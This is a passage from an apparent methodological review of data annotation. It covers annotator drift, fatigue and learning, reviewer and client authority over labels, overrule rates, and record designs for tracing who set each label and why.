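Here pᵢ is the share of tweets that get label i. The final dataset is about 15% positive, 42% negative and 43% neutral, so the average run would be 1.62 even without autopilot. With 10% positive, 30% negative and 60% neutral, it would be 1.85, enough to set off the alarm. A project should therefore shuffle each annotator's labels many times and check whether the annotator's actual average run is longer than the average in nearly all of the shuffles.

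Speed is a poor sign of fatigue in this dataset. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, possibly because of practice rather than fatigue.

#### Where the students disagreed

In 1,448 of roughly 2,080 disagreeing pairs, one label was "negative" and the other was "neutral". The guidelines required annotators to mark a factual report of a bad event as neutral and to reserve "negative" for openly evaluative language. If a student forgot that rule or began to read it differently, the extra disagreements would mostly be between these two labels, whereas careless clicking would spread them across all the labels.

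The paper's results section describes this confusion as stronger in the later batches, but its discussion section describes it as stable and attributes the fall in kappa to a general increase in confusion across all pairs of labels. The released labels should be enough to determine which account is correct.

The kappa scores can't show which student changed, because no student labelled the same tweet twice. Agreement would fall if one student became stricter, if all three became careless, or if the later tweets were more ambiguous. The researchers found that a tweet's length and the software's confidence that it was in Setswana made little difference, but neither measures irony, which they name as a source of the ambiguity. If all three students had drifted in the same direction, kappa might not have fallen.

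The researchers advise future projects to repeat a few training tweets at the start of each batch. This would show whether annotators still apply the agreed rules. But the annotators have already discussed those tweets, so hidden anchor items that nobody has discussed would better test their own judgement.

### Learning from the work

*How Annotation Trains Annotators* reports a study designed to have annotators label some dialogues twice. The 25 annotators looked for 20 techniques of social influence, such as flattery, in AI-generated dialogues aimed at adolescents. Ten were experts in psychology or communication, and the other 15 were teachers, parents and adolescents. Each person labelled 30 dialogues in the first week, about 175 others over the next two weeks, and the original 30 again in the last week. They also described the likely consequences of giving in to the influence.

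| Measure | Experts | Others |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with own earlier labels (alpha) | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| Agreement within the group, first round (alpha) | 0.38 | 0.29 |
| Agreement within the group, last round (alpha) | 0.41 | 0.29 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, first round | 2.28 | 2.45 |
| Consequences listed per dialogue, last round | 3.27 | 2.51 |

The experts were more consistent, but even they changed many labels. The researchers point out that perfect consistency would rule out any gain in competence. An annotator who gives all 30 dialogues the same labels three weeks later has corrected none of her early mistakes. This argument assumes that she made some mistakes at the start, and it applies only to learning that changes the labels. The same paper also counts doing equally good work in less time as a gain.

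The direction of label changes can help distinguish learning from random inconsistency. Annotators used almost the same number of technique labels in both rounds (1,821 and 1,816), but on average they kept only 65% of their original choices. They often replaced "liking" with "labeling", and use of "labeling" rose by 46% while "liking" fell by 25%. Random slips should have changed labels about equally in both directions, so the annotators seem to have changed how they distinguished the two techniques. There was no set of correct answers to show whether the new distinction was better.

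The written answers make fatigue less likely as the main cause. The experts listed 43% more consequences even though their average time per dialogue fell from 6.6 to 5.9 minutes, and tired people would probably write less. But their workload rating rose from 50.8 to 60.6, with higher scores for effort and frustration, so they may have become both more skilled and more tired.

New instructions are harder to exclude because the researchers held a session after the first 30 dialogues to answer questions and clear up technical misunderstandings. They avoided using any dialogue as an example, but their answers could still have changed how people applied the labels. A second group that labelled the same 30 dialogues twice without the work in between would have shown how much of the change came from practice.

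The researchers also tested whether the later labels were better for training language models. With 30 labelled examples in its prompt, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.521 using the first-round labels and 0.536 using the last-round labels, where 1 is a perfect match. The small improvement is weak evidence of quality, because the researchers scored the model against labels that the same people had given in the middle two weeks, which also came after the question session. The last-round labels may have matched these better because they followed the same habits, good or bad.

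### Drift within one session

Annotators can also change within an hour or so, which is easiest to see when the items have known answers. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* (Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick, 2026) examines CIFAR-10H, a dataset in which 2,571 crowd workers each sorted 200 small images into ten categories, such as "cat" and "truck". Their accuracy averaged 94.9%, but for 18 of them it fell by more than ten percentage points from the first 100 images to the second 100.

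Other workers stayed accurate on the same images, so harder images don't explain the drops. Chance probably doesn't explain most of them either. If all 2,571 workers had a steady accuracy of 95%, only one or two would show a drop that large by luck, though less accurate workers would add a few more. Counting the workers who improved by as much would help test this, since luck produces rises and drops equally often.

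Such drift took a different form in each of three workers. One was nearly perfect for about 120 images and then got much worse. Another fell briefly to about 15% accuracy in the middle of the session and recovered. A third improved at first, stayed near perfect for most of the session, then declined and partly recovered. Comparing the two halves of a session suits the first worker's pattern best, while a running average over 20 images is much more informative for the second's.

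Nine of the 18 had passed the dataset's attention checks. The session had ten checks, about one for every 20 images, so a person could lose concentration for a while and fail only one. Only 0.7% of workers in this dataset drifted seriously, but the task was easy and the session short.

Recovery after a break is the best sign that tiredness caused a change in an annotator's labels. Mou and colleagues cite a study of 117,402 radiology reports, in which the similarity between trainees' drafts and the final reports fell over the working day but partly recovered around lunch. A change of view about what a scan shows would not reverse after a lunch break. Because the mix of cases may also vary by the hour, a similar analysis of comments should assign them to times of day at random.

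Toxicity labels are rarely as certain as "cat" or "truck". A prescriptive project can mix in, as checks, comments that its written rules clearly settle. In a descriptive project, the safest approach is to repeat a few anchor items at different points in the session and compare each annotator's answers to the same item.

### Image tags before and during 2020

*The Consensus Trap*, by Munir and colleagues, cites image tags about race and weight as evidence that labels depend on when they were made. The example comes from *It's About Time* (Christoforou, Barlas and Otterbacher, 2021), which compares tags from December 2018 with tags from May and June 2020, during the COVID-19 pandemic and the protests against racial discrimination in the US. Both times, US crowd workers described the same 597 portraits with ten tags each, with three workers per portrait.

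The results are more mixed than the later summary suggests. Workers mentioned race more often in 2020 than in 2018 when describing Black people, but less often when describing White or Latino people. The overall share of race tags did not change significantly. In 2018, portraits of Black people had received the fewest race tags of any group. The number of portraits that at least one worker tagged as overweight rose from 43 to 77. The researchers also expected the pandemic to increase tags about symptoms and general health, but neither increased significantly.

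The researchers could not invite the 2018 workers back in 2020, and they make no causal claim. The lockdowns may have brought different people to the platform, so the tags could have changed without anyone changing their mind. The statistical tests also count every tag separately, although one worker could supply up to 200 by describing 20 portraits. As few as 90 people could have produced all the 2020 tags, so a handful who habitually mentioned weight would have had a noticeable effect.

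A project that repeats anchor items throughout annotation will have labels from before an unexpected event, so it can compare how labels change on related and unrelated items. Suppose that, after a police shooting, the share of anchor comments that the same annotators label toxic rises by 12 percentage points for comments about the police and by 2 points for comments about football. General fatigue or a stricter mood is unlikely to explain the 10-point difference, but a new labelling rule about the police could, so the project also needs to check its log of instructions.

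Christoforou and colleagues recommend recording major local and global events during the work, and asking workers how closely they follow the news and whether an image causes them stress. They suggest that asking these questions before the task might reduce the influence of events, but they did not test this. The questions could also remind workers of the events, so a project that only wants to record the events' influence should ask afterwards.

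### Dividing variation among items, people and occasions

Instead of explaining each change separately, a statistical model can estimate how much of the variation comes from the items, from the annotators and from the occasion. Chew and colleagues propose a framework for this, which in simplified form is:

tendencyᵢⱼₜ = μⱼ + βⱼ + ρᵢ + δᵢⱼ + σᵢⱼₜ

The left side is the tendency of annotator i to give item j a particular label on occasion t. A further formula turns this tendency into a probability. For the comment about "you people", the parts would be:

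- **μⱼ**, the reading that annotators share
- **βⱼ**, how difficult or ambiguous the comment is for everybody
- **ρᵢ**, the annotator's general habits, such as A's strictness with all comments
- **δᵢⱼ**, the annotator's own lasting reading of this comment, such as A's response to a phrase she has heard used against her
- **σᵢⱼₜ**, passing influences, such as a noisy room or a tired evening

If several annotators label the same items once, the model can separate differences between items from general differences between annotators. It can't separate an annotator's lasting reading of a comment from a slip unless the same people label the same items again, because either could explain a single unusual label. To detect fatigue that affected all of an annotator's labels one evening, the project needs many repeated items from each of several dated sessions.

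Suppose annotators A and B each change 20% of their own labels when they see the comments again, and disagree with each other on 30%. If they had identical tendencies on every comment, they would disagree with each other as often as with themselves, which is 20% of the time. As a first estimate, then, 20 of the 30 percentage points could be inconsistency, and only the other 10 reflect lasting differences between them.

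In the two-week test by Abercrombie and colleagues, which used contentious items, people changed 25.8% of their own labels and disagreed with others on 33.3%. By the same calculation, roughly three quarters of the disagreement could be inconsistency. This assumes that nobody remembered their first answers or changed their views in the meantime.

Chew and colleagues applied their framework to the VariErr data. When they counted any departure from the consensus label as an error, the variance was much larger between items (0.55) than between annotators (0.09) or rounds (0.05). But this type of model fixes the remaining variance at π²/3, or about 3.29, so items, annotators and rounds together account for only about 17% of the total. The figure for rounds is especially uncertain, because there were only two, and in the second the annotators judged explanations instead of labelling the items again.

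The framework also leaves out lasting changes of view, which longitudinal annotation is meant to find. It treats an annotator's own reading as stable and everything that varies between occasions as temporary. If A changes her mind for good, her new view fits neither category. Chew and colleagues acknowledge that they did not model learning or fatigue and suggest collecting more repeated measurements.

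Showing items a third time can help distinguish a lasting change from inconsistency. Suppose that A changed her label on 40 anchor items, and the project shows her those items again before revealing any of her earlier answers. If there are only two possible labels and she was merely inconsistent, her third label is equally likely to match the first or the second. If she keeps the newer label on 30 of the 40, the p-value is about 0.002, by the same coin-toss reasoning as the McNemar test, so her change has probably lasted. She may remember some of her second answers, so the project should leave another long gap before the third showing. It should also ask for her reasons, because the change could still be due to learning or a new rule.

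### What to do with old labels

A project should always keep the original label and its date, even when it replaces the label for training. Later users may need the view from a particular period, and nobody can check a correction without the original. Christoforou and colleagues also recommend releasing the raw answers where possible, with a description of when people gave them and what was happening at the time.

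How a project should handle the affected labels depends on the cause. If annotator A's accuracy collapsed in the last hour of a shift, the project should collect that hour's labels again and keep the rest. In a prescriptive project, labels from her first days of learning are worth collecting again because they may break the rules. In a descriptive project, they may be honest first impressions, and the client has to decide whether it wants those or practised judgements. If an annotator is randomly inconsistent, the project should collect more labels per item, because a new label from the same person will be no more reliable than the old one.

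A lasting change of opinion does not make the earlier label a mistake. A filter that will run next year should probably use the newer view, but a study of how people saw the comments in an earlier month needs the older one. When labels span a major event, it is best to publish results for each period before combining them.

Reweighting keeps every label but gives some more weight than others. It suits a dataset that contains too many labels from one period. Suppose a project collects 6,000 labels during a month of unrest and 2,000 in each of three quieter months. Giving each label from the month of unrest a weight of one third makes all four months count equally.

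Some projects may prefer to reduce the weight of labels steadily with age:

weight = 2^(−age / half-life)

If labels lose weight with age at a half-life of one year, a label from two years ago counts a quarter as much as a new one. The half-life is usually a guess, though. The weighting also makes the model learn less about subjects that only the older comments cover, even if opinions about them never changed.

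Relabelling a random sample shows whether either method is necessary. Suppose annotators originally labelled 20% of comments toxic. When they relabel the sample, they reject 10% of the old toxic labels and mark 5% of the other comments toxic. The toxic share under current judgements would be 0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.05, or 22%. This corrects the total without relabelling everything, but it doesn't identify which labels outside the sample are out of date.

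Collecting every label again is affordable when the items are short. The earlier estimate put 30,000 bare comment labels at £675. A six-minute dialogue label costs 90 pence at the same hourly rate, 40 times as much as a comment label, so a client would want good evidence of a problem before paying to repeat those. In either case, some of the original annotators should relabel part of the data. If only new people do the work, both the annotators and the date will have changed, and the project team won't be able to tell which change affected the labels.

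## Recording who had authority over the labels

Annotator A changed her own label, but a reviewer changed annotator C's, and the reviewer's change determined what the client published. The people running a project can record such decisions only if they know who can make them. The idea of recording authority draws heavily on fieldwork inside annotation companies.

### Fieldwork at two annotation companies

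Miceli, Schuessler and Yang (2020), in *Between Subjectivity and Imposition*, studied how people at two vendors decided what images showed. The Buenos Aires vendor employed about 200 data workers, mainly young people from very poor neighbourhoods, at the legal minimum wage of $1.70 an hour. The Sofia vendor had three salaried staff and about 60 freelancers, nearly all refugees from the Middle East, whom it paid by the picture. The researchers watched the work for several weeks in mid-2019 and drew on 24 interviews, including some with managers at vendors in Iraq, Kenya and India and with staff at a Berlin company that commissions labelled images.

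At both vendors, reviewers checked the annotators' work, quality analysts made further checks, and the client could overrule everyone. Some vendors placed team leaders and project managers in between. Large clients sometimes added another layer by sending the same data to several vendors or hiring consultants to evaluate them.

Miceli and colleagues report that annotators at both vendors more often settled doubts by asking a superior than by discussing them with each other. Elisabeth, a reviewer in Buenos Aires, took questions she couldn't answer to her team leader, who could ask a quality analyst, who could ask the client. She also recalled a project where she had been certain of her interpretation until the client rejected it and she concluded that she had been wrong.

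In the "gas station project", the client, a large local company, asked several vendors to count and classify the vehicles in camera footage of a petrol station, but did not specify the categories. It planned to sign a contract with the best vendor. In Buenos Aires, three annotators, a reviewer, a team leader and a quality analyst looked at a 60-minute video together and agreed on cars, buses, trucks, motorcycles and vans. Annotators then suggested adding pick-ups, SUVs and semi-trucks, which the team leader and the analyst approved.

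The team wasn't sure whether an SUV was a car or whether ambulances needed their own category. Nati, the quality analyst, explained how they decided: "We try to guess what the client would value the most." She also noticed that the work went faster if each annotator counted only one kind of vehicle. But then nobody would check the counts, and she did not expect the client to pay for a second count.

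### Asking what the client wants

From cases like this, Miceli and colleagues conclude that annotators who have to interpret data ask "what would the client want?" rather than what the data contains. They call this the imposition of meaning and argue that it works best when nobody notices it. In another project, a client asked the Sofia vendor to label faces by sex, age band and one of seven ethnicities, including "Caucasian" and "Korean". Ali, who managed the project, found the task easy and said that no annotator had asked him about it.

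The study gives good evidence of who settled doubts. The researchers saw it happen, people in different jobs described it in similar terms, and managers at other vendors also defined quality as doing what the client expects. Its evidence of what annotators were thinking is weaker. The gas station team was competing for a contract, so it had an unusually strong reason to guess the client's preferences. The researchers also chose vendors with traditional hierarchies because they expected decisions to be easier to trace there. In Sofia, the company proposed the interviewees, most of whom spoke limited English, and other workers helped translate for two of them.

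The theory is also difficult to disprove, because any reaction from an annotator can be taken as support for it. If he objects to a category, this shows that the client imposed it, and if he finds it obvious, he is too used to the imposition to notice it. Ali may just have thought that the faces were easy to classify. The researchers didn't compare labels made with and without a client's influence, so the study can't show how many labels that influence changed. The experiment by Röttger and colleagues comes closer to this comparison, but it tested the effect of detailed guidelines rather than the effect of having a boss.

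*The Data-Production Dispositif* (Miceli and Posada, 2022) extends the evidence to 210 instruction documents and 55 interviews, covering an Argentine vendor and three platforms used by workers in Venezuela. Several code names and at least one long quotation in the Argentine part also appear in the earlier study, so that part is not an independent test. In the Venezuelan part, which is new, instructions included threats of bans and loss of pay, and annotators banned before earning the minimum payout of $5 to $12 lost what they had earned.

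One of the Venezuelan workers, Gonzalo, said that clients would not count "kick the latinos out" as hateful, although a Latino would read it differently, and that they marked answers that differed from their own view as wrong. This is better evidence of imposition than Ali's easy agreement, because Gonzalo knew his own answer would have been different. However, Miceli and Posada found their interviewees through online worker groups, whose members may be more aware of such conflicts than other annotators.

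### Turning four questions into fields

Miceli and colleagues propose that a dataset's documentation should answer four questions. Whose product do the annotations serve, and how? Whose reasoning is behind the categories? Who resolved discrepancies? Who decided whether the labels were correct?

The first two questions have one answer per project, while the answers to the last two may differ from label to label. The terms of work form a third level. The table gives invented entries for the toxicity project.

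| Level | Field | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| Project | Client and product | Discussion site; a filter that hides toxic comments |
| Project | Funder | The client |
| Project | Vendor and subcontractors | One vendor, no subcontractors |
| Project | Author of the categories | The client's product team, which dropped "borderline" |
| Project | Final say in disputes | The client's policy manager |
| Working terms | Pay basis | £9 an hour |
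| Working terms | Penalties | No more work for anyone overruled on 15% of checked labels |
| Working terms | Right to refuse | Annotators may skip five comments a day |
| Working terms | Channel for objections | Team leader; 14 objections, 2 passed to the client, 1 rule changed |
| Label | Each value and its date | "Not toxic", then "toxic" |
| Label | Role and employer of whoever set it | Annotator, vendor; reviewer, vendor |
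| Label | Ground for the decision | Rule number, free text or "none given" |

The vendor field is often hard to fill in from public documents. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of what AI developers disclose, quotes Anthropic as saying it works with "several data work platforms", which manage the workers, but the quoted statement doesn't name them. Vendors may also pass parts of a large job to other vendors. Workers can sometimes help reconstruct the chain of vendors, as in *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), where members of the project pooled what they knew about the companies involved.

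If a client recruits annotators from particular communities, the record should also cover people who declined. *RelAItionship Building* (2025), a study of recruitment for participatory AI projects, recommends documenting refusals because they can show which communities are missing and why. It also recommends documenting funding and institutional support.

*CrowdWorkSheets* asks about pay and feedback channels, but penalties can take less obvious forms. At an Indian vendor described in *Whose AI Dream?* (2022), tasks that annotators had to redo after a rejection did not count towards their daily target. *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine*, a report on US data workers by the Communications Workers of America union, lists unpaid training, loss of access to work and unclear evaluation metrics among the workers' problems.

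Annotators may also be unable to see how a vendor judges them. *Scalable multilingual PII annotation for responsible AI in LLMs* (2025) describes a project in which annotators marked personal information but only reviewers could see the quality rubric on the platform. Managers used the rubric scores to decide whom to retrain or remove. By contrast, *ReportLogic* (2026) reports that its researchers fixed annotators' pay in advance, regardless of the results, and let them withdraw without penalty.

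The objections field should contain counts, since annotators can have a channel for objections that rarely reach the client. Miceli and Posada found that concerns at the Argentine vendor passed through several managers and hardly ever reached the client. An entry of "14 objections, 2 passed to the client" would show this problem, which "annotators may contact their team leader" would leave out.

Who has the final say on labels can change a project's results. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that one validation figure for an automatic classifier changed as the researchers improved their checks. It was 0.950 after a first, one-sided review, 0.975 against a second annotator's labels, and 0.900 against labels that a third person had helped to settle. A reader who sees only one of these figures needs to know whose labels it relied on.

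Researchers can also keep their own labels when other people disagree. For *Auditing Provenance Sensitivity in LLM Agent Action Selection* (2026), independent annotators relabelled 2,400 items, and their consensus matched 78.9% of the researchers' original labels. The main analyses still use the originals. The researchers disclosed this and released the relabelling records, so anyone who trusts the annotators more can recalculate the results that depend directly on the labels.

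### The decision trail of one comment

A decision trail is the ordered record of every value a label has had, who set it, in what role and on what ground. This is the trail for "You people always make it about yourselves":

| Step | When | Decision | Made by | Ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Week 5 | Version 2 of the instructions | Vendor's guideline writer, at the client's request | The labels missed veiled insults |
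| 2 | Week 6, Monday | A: toxic | Annotator | "People say this about my ethnic group" |
| 3 | Week 6, Monday | B: not toxic | Annotator | "I can't see anyone leaving over it" |
| 4 | Week 6, Tuesday | C: not toxic | Annotator | "Football fans winding each other up" |
| 5 | Week 6, Thursday | C changed to toxic | Reviewer | Version 2, rule on hostile generalisations |
| 6 | Week 6, Friday | Final label: toxic | Software | Majority of the current labels |

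A reader can now undo step 5, or trace it back to the client's request in step 1, although the client never saw the comment.

B's label arguably broke the new rule too, because the rule covers hostile generalisations whether or not anyone would leave over them. The reviewer never saw B's answer because it wasn't in her sample. The project should record which labels a reviewer checked and left unchanged. Otherwise, a label that nobody checked looks the same as one that a reviewer approved.

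The instructions need their own entry because clients sometimes change them mid-project. Miceli and Posada found a document for labelling road images that told annotators to use "pedestrian" for people sitting on the ground. Below that instruction, under the heading "UPDATE!!", the client had moved people sitting or lying on the ground to a new label, "pedestrian lying down". A person sitting on the ground could therefore have either label, depending on when an annotator labelled the image.

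Some projects already keep much of this information. For *Can LLMs Follow the Pulse of a Crisis?* (2026), two annotators labelled each comment about Bangladesh's July uprising, and a "senior validator" settled disagreements. The log for each disputed comment contains both original labels, the annotators' confidence, the validator's decision and the final label. Adding the validator's reason would make the log more useful.

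Vendors may also keep records that they don't publish. Miceli and colleagues wrote in 2020 that nobody recorded who took part in decisions about data or what criteria they used. But the later study reports that the Argentine vendor logged clients' changes to the instructions as "insurance", so that if a client complained, it could prove it had followed the instructions.

### What an overrule rate means

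With decision trails for a whole dataset, a project can calculate how often people in each role overrule the labels they check:

overrule rate = labels changed / labels checked

Suppose the toxicity project has 30,000 labels and the following checks.

| Checked by | Labels checked | Labels changed | Overrule rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers | 3,000 | 240 | 8% |
| Quality analyst | 500 | 20 | 4% |
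| Client | 200 | 50 | 25% |

If the vendor had recorded only the changes, a reader might divide them by all 30,000 labels and conclude that reviewers disagreed with annotators less than 1% of the time.

The client's 25% is also misleading, because it combines randomly sampled labels with disputed ones. Suppose the client changed 5 of 100 randomly sampled labels and 45 of 100 disputed labels that the vendor had passed on. It would then disagree with about 5% of ordinary labels, much like the quality analyst. The record should state how each label was chosen for checking, so that readers can calculate the two rates separately.

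Even a rate from a random sample doesn't show whether the people with authority were correcting mistakes or imposing their own interpretation. The recorded grounds are the first thing to examine. Suppose the reviewers' 240 changes divide as follows:

- In 130 cases, the reviewer cited a rule that the annotator had at the time. These are probably mistakes, at least by the client's definition.
- In 70, the reviewer cited the new rule, but the annotator had worked under the old instructions. The client had changed its policy, and the annotator had made no mistake.
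- In 40, the reviewer gave no ground. A reader knows only that the reviewer had the power to change the label.

The first group needs another check, because a reviewer can cite a rule that doesn't settle which label is right. The project could give 60 of the 130 comments to people outside the vendor, along with the instructions in force at the time, but hide the annotator's and reviewer's labels. If the outsiders choose the reviewer's label for 54 of the 60, most of the changes were corrections. If they choose it for only 30, the rule allows both readings, and the reviewer's label stood because of the reviewer's position.

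A project can also build this kind of check into the review. In *AFVE-Bench* (2026), the reviewer who settles the labels records a judgement before seeing the raters' answers. The reviewer then sees the answers, without names and in random order, and records a final decision with evidence, a reason code and a confidence level. The record therefore shows whether the reviewer changed her mind after seeing the answers.

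Even a blind check can show only that the reviewer applied the client's rule correctly. B might accept that his label broke the rule but still believe that nobody would leave over the comment. Correcting his label would then also impose the client's view on him. That is the purpose of review in a prescriptive project, but in a descriptive project, replacing B's opinion damages the data. Reviewers there should change only slips, such as a click on the wrong button, and only if the annotator confirms them.

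Reviewers also need a way to record that an item has no single right answer. In *SafeTutors* (2026), a test of AI tutoring systems, 57 of 1,500 questions passed one stage of annotation but seemed not to fit their category in the next. The project removed 21 as faulty and kept the other 36, which were valid but ambiguous, and flagged them in the metadata. If the reviewer had been able to flag the comment about "you people" in the same way, she could have left C's label unchanged.

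Using overrule rates to judge individual annotators is risky. In an example from *Adjudicator* (2025), an AI system for correcting labels ruled that a junior reviewer had made an error, citing the contributors' roles and overrule rates as support. Suppose reviewers repeatedly overrule annotator A because the client's definition excludes insults that she recognises. Her overrule rate rises, and the system then treats her next label as less credible, even if the only problem is the definition.

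### Seven internal and forty external annotators

An annotator's position can affect their work even if nobody overrules them. *A Longitudinal Study on Different Annotator Feedback Loops in Complex RAG Tasks* (Rosenthal, Hanafi and colleagues, 2025) compared two groups of annotators at IBM over about a year. Seven internal annotators worked for the same company as the researchers, could message them directly and earned an hourly wage. Forty external annotators worked through a vendor, whose representative relayed messages, and were paid for each accepted conversation.

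Both groups wrote conversations to test chatbots that look up documents before answering, a method known as retrieval-augmented generation. An annotator asked a question, checked the passages the software found, searched for better ones and corrected the chatbot's answer. The researchers wanted difficult conversations, which need many corrections and draw on many different passages. The table gives averages per conversation.

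| Measure | External, pilot | Internal, pilot | External, main phase | Internal, main phase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 4.0 | 3.7 | 4.2 | 7.6 |
| Corrected answers | 1.1 | 1.5 | 3.0 | 7.0 |
| Different relevant passages | 4.5 | 4.0 | 7.3 | 17.1 |

The internal annotators were also older and more experienced. Six of the seven were over 60, compared with none of the 24 external annotators who answered a survey. Five of the seven had at least five years of annotation experience, while 16 of the 24 had less than three. These differences alone could explain why the internal group did better in the main phase.

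The pilot gives some reason to think that age and experience don't explain everything. The groups produced similar conversations at first, when they presumably differed just as much in both. The gap opened after the researchers gave feedback, which the internal group received in meetings and the external group as revised materials through the vendor. Still, experienced people may make better use of feedback, so experience may be part of the cause.

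Pay may also help explain why the internal group's conversations were longer. Someone paid by the conversation has more reason to stop after four questions than someone paid by the hour. Internal annotators reported taking 60 to 75 minutes per conversation and external annotators 30 to 45. At the midpoints, both groups took about nine minutes per question, so these rough figures don't suggest that the internal group spent more time on each question.

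Length also accounts for much of the difference in the other measures. The internal conversations used 2.3 times as many different passages in total, but only about 1.3 times as many per question. The remaining gap may be an underestimate, because the vendor had rejected 309 of the 800 external conversations before the researchers calculated these figures.

Internal annotators then reviewed both groups' work. They accepted 87% of their own group's conversations and 69% of the external group's. Rosenthal and colleagues acknowledge that the reviewers may have preferred their own group's work. As a check, the researchers looked at automatic comments on possible faults. These appeared on 74% of the external conversations that reviewers rejected, but also on 60% of those they accepted, so the comments only weakly support the reviewers' decisions. Hiding which group had written each conversation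 would have been a better safeguard.

To isolate the effect of direct contact, researchers could give it to a randomly chosen half of the external annotators and pay everyone in the same way. Without such an experiment, a dataset that mixes the two groups should at least record each annotator's employer, pay basis and contact with the researchers. A user could then check whether a model does worse on conversations from one group.

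The groups also had unequal influence over the instructions. Internal annotators' questions helped the researchers improve the guidelines for everyone, but the researchers received no comments from the external group on the training materials. *MENLO* (2025), which collected judgements of language quality, divided the work similarly. A vendor supplied three annotators for each of 47 languages, and the researchers directly hired one expert for each of 43. The experts commented on the guidelines, and the researchers compared the vendor's annotators against the experts' labels.

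### Pressure that formal roles miss

A decision trail for the gas station project would show that the vendor's team created the categories, with no intervention by the client. But the team was trying to guess the client's wishes throughout. Similarly, a low overrule rate may mean that annotators agree with the client, or that they have learned to anticipate what the client wants.

Annotators also influence each other outside official channels. Miceli and Posada describe Venezuelan workers who wrote guides in Spanish for their colleagues because two platforms gave instructions only in English and the third used faulty automatic translations. One guide to a hate speech task included tips for avoiding a ban. If many annotators use the same guide, their agreement may come from its writer's interpretation instead of the client's instructions, and the official record won't mention the guide's writer.

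Someone outside the vendor can survey annotators anonymously about whose judgement they tried to give and what guidance they used. The client can also test for pressure by promising a random half of the annotators full pay for a week, whatever the reviewers decide. If that half labels more comments toxic than the other half does, fear of rejection was probably suppressing such labels. The annotators have to believe the promise, however, and those who hope for more work next month may still try to please the client.

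Job titles cause another problem because their meaning varies between organisations. In *SafeTutors*, a "senior researcher" with expertise in learning sciences settled the 152 of 3,600 items on which three crowd workers had all disagreed. The "senior validator" in the Bangladeshi project reviewed every disagreement between two annotators but passed difficult cases to a panel. At the Indian vendor in *Whose AI Dream?*, "senior quality control analysts" were the middle of three levels of control, below the client or project manager.

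A record should therefore state whether each person could see other people's labels, change them, reject work, rewrite the instructions or make a final decision. The reviewer in the toxicity project could do the first three but not the last two. A user can compare that description with another dataset's without knowing how either company uses the word "senior".

The role field also needs a value for AI models. In *ARBOR* (2026), a study of errors in AI reasoning, a language model labelled every step in 120 reasoning records, and other models relabelled the steps using written rules. A person decided only the remaining disagreements. Calling these labels "human-reviewed" would hide that agreement between models settled the other labels. The record should identify each model and version, and whoever wrote the rules it followed.

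### Why annotators may want a standard

The fieldwork also contains evidence for central authority. Annotators at both vendors told Miceli and colleagues that clear instructions and fewer categories made their work easier, and the gas station team felt uneasy without them. The researchers write that standardisation is not fundamentally harmful, and that they are concerned about standards guided only by profit.

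Consistency can also matter for safety. A Venezuelan worker explained to Miceli and Posada why her platform told people to think like a machine when labelling images for self-driving cars. If she labelled a police car as an ordinary car, the vehicle might learn to treat it as one. It would not help the client if each annotator used their own definition of a police car.

Even projects that set out to share authority need some common categories. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Cruxên and colleagues (2026) invited journalists and activists to label news reports about the killing of women and other gender-related violence. 79 people from 35 countries took part. The researchers drafted a list of good and bad reporting practices, and participants proposed changes, such as a category for passive wording that excuses the perpetrator.

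Participants in the first workshop could not agree on a single list for all countries, disagreeing, for example, about whether a report should give the exact location of a crime. The researchers then held separate workshops in Spanish and English. The Spanish speakers, most of whom came from Latin America, reached what Gao and colleagues call a "tactical consensus", a negotiated agreement that is good enough for a particular use. The English speakers, who came from places as far apart as Nepal and Kenya, found this harder.

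The researchers still held some authority. They turned the workshop discussions into revised categories, and they set the pay for later annotation without consulting participants, partly because budgets and payment rules left little to negotiate. Some participants also became discussion leaders and received $100 instead of $60 for that role. A fair record of this project would credit both researchers and participants with creating the categories, give the dates when people changed roles, and state that the researchers alone set the pay.

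## Storing the records and deciding what to release

Annotator C marked the comment about "you people" not toxic and gave a reason, but a reviewer overruled him. If the vendor keeps his reason in a survey tool, his repeated labels in a spreadsheet and the reviewer's change in a third system, it may have all the facts but be unable to connect them. But connecting them makes C easier to identify, so a project should plan storage and release together.

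### Seven linked tables

A workable design has seven tables that refer to each other by identifiers. The entries below are invented.

| Table | One row for each | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Items | Text, as annotators saw it | I-2051: "You people always make it about yourselves.", without the surrounding conversation |
| Labelling events | Decision about a label | E1: person P17 labels I-2051 "not toxic" on Tuesday of week 6, in role R3, under version 2 |
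| Rationales | Reason that somebody gave | For E1, in free text, requested after the label: "Football fans winding each other up" |
| Annotators | Person who sets or checks labels | P17 (annotator C): man, aged 25 to 34, northern region |
| Roles | Period in which a person held a role | R3: P17 is an annotator at the vendor from week 1 and cannot see or change other people's labels |
| Instruction versions | Version of the rules | Version 2: full text, in force from week 5, written by the vendor at the client's request |
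| Outside events | Dated event that could affect labels | Week 7: fans fight after a local football match |

Roles need their own table because people change jobs. If C becomes a reviewer in week 13 and the vendor just updates his entry, his old labels will look like a reviewer's decisions. Reasons also need their own table because a label can have several reasons or none. Keeping them separate also lets the project withhold the reasons without changing the labels.

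Nobody should edit a labelling event. A correction is a new row that points to the old one, as in a decision trail. The record of C's label then has four events, all under version 2 of the instructions.

| Event | When | Who | Label | Link | Reason or ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| E1 | Week 6, Tuesday | C, annotator | not toxic | none | "Football fans winding each other up" |
| E2 | Week 6, Thursday | Reviewer | toxic | overrules E1 | Rule on hostile generalisations |
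| E3 | Week 6, Friday | Software | toxic (final) | counts E2 and the labels from A and B | Majority |
| E4 | Week 8, Tuesday | C, annotator | not toxic | repeats E1 | "Sounds like two sets of fans" |

In week 8, C answered again without seeing his earlier label or the reviewer's. He gave the same label for much the same reason, and the software did not count his second answer as an extra vote. The football violence in week 7 can't explain his reading, because he had already mentioned football in week 6.

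If the reviewer had overwritten E1, the file would show "toxic" in week 6 and "not toxic" in week 8, both under C's identifier. A reader would wrongly conclude that C had changed their mind. So a project can't measure changes of mind reliably unless it also records who overruled whom.

### Why summaries cannot replace events

Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets*, argue that some information about how people made a dataset belongs inside the dataset. They compare this to the way a digital photograph's file stores the date, time and camera settings with the image. A label should likewise come with information about who gave it, so that it doesn't look like a "view from nowhere".

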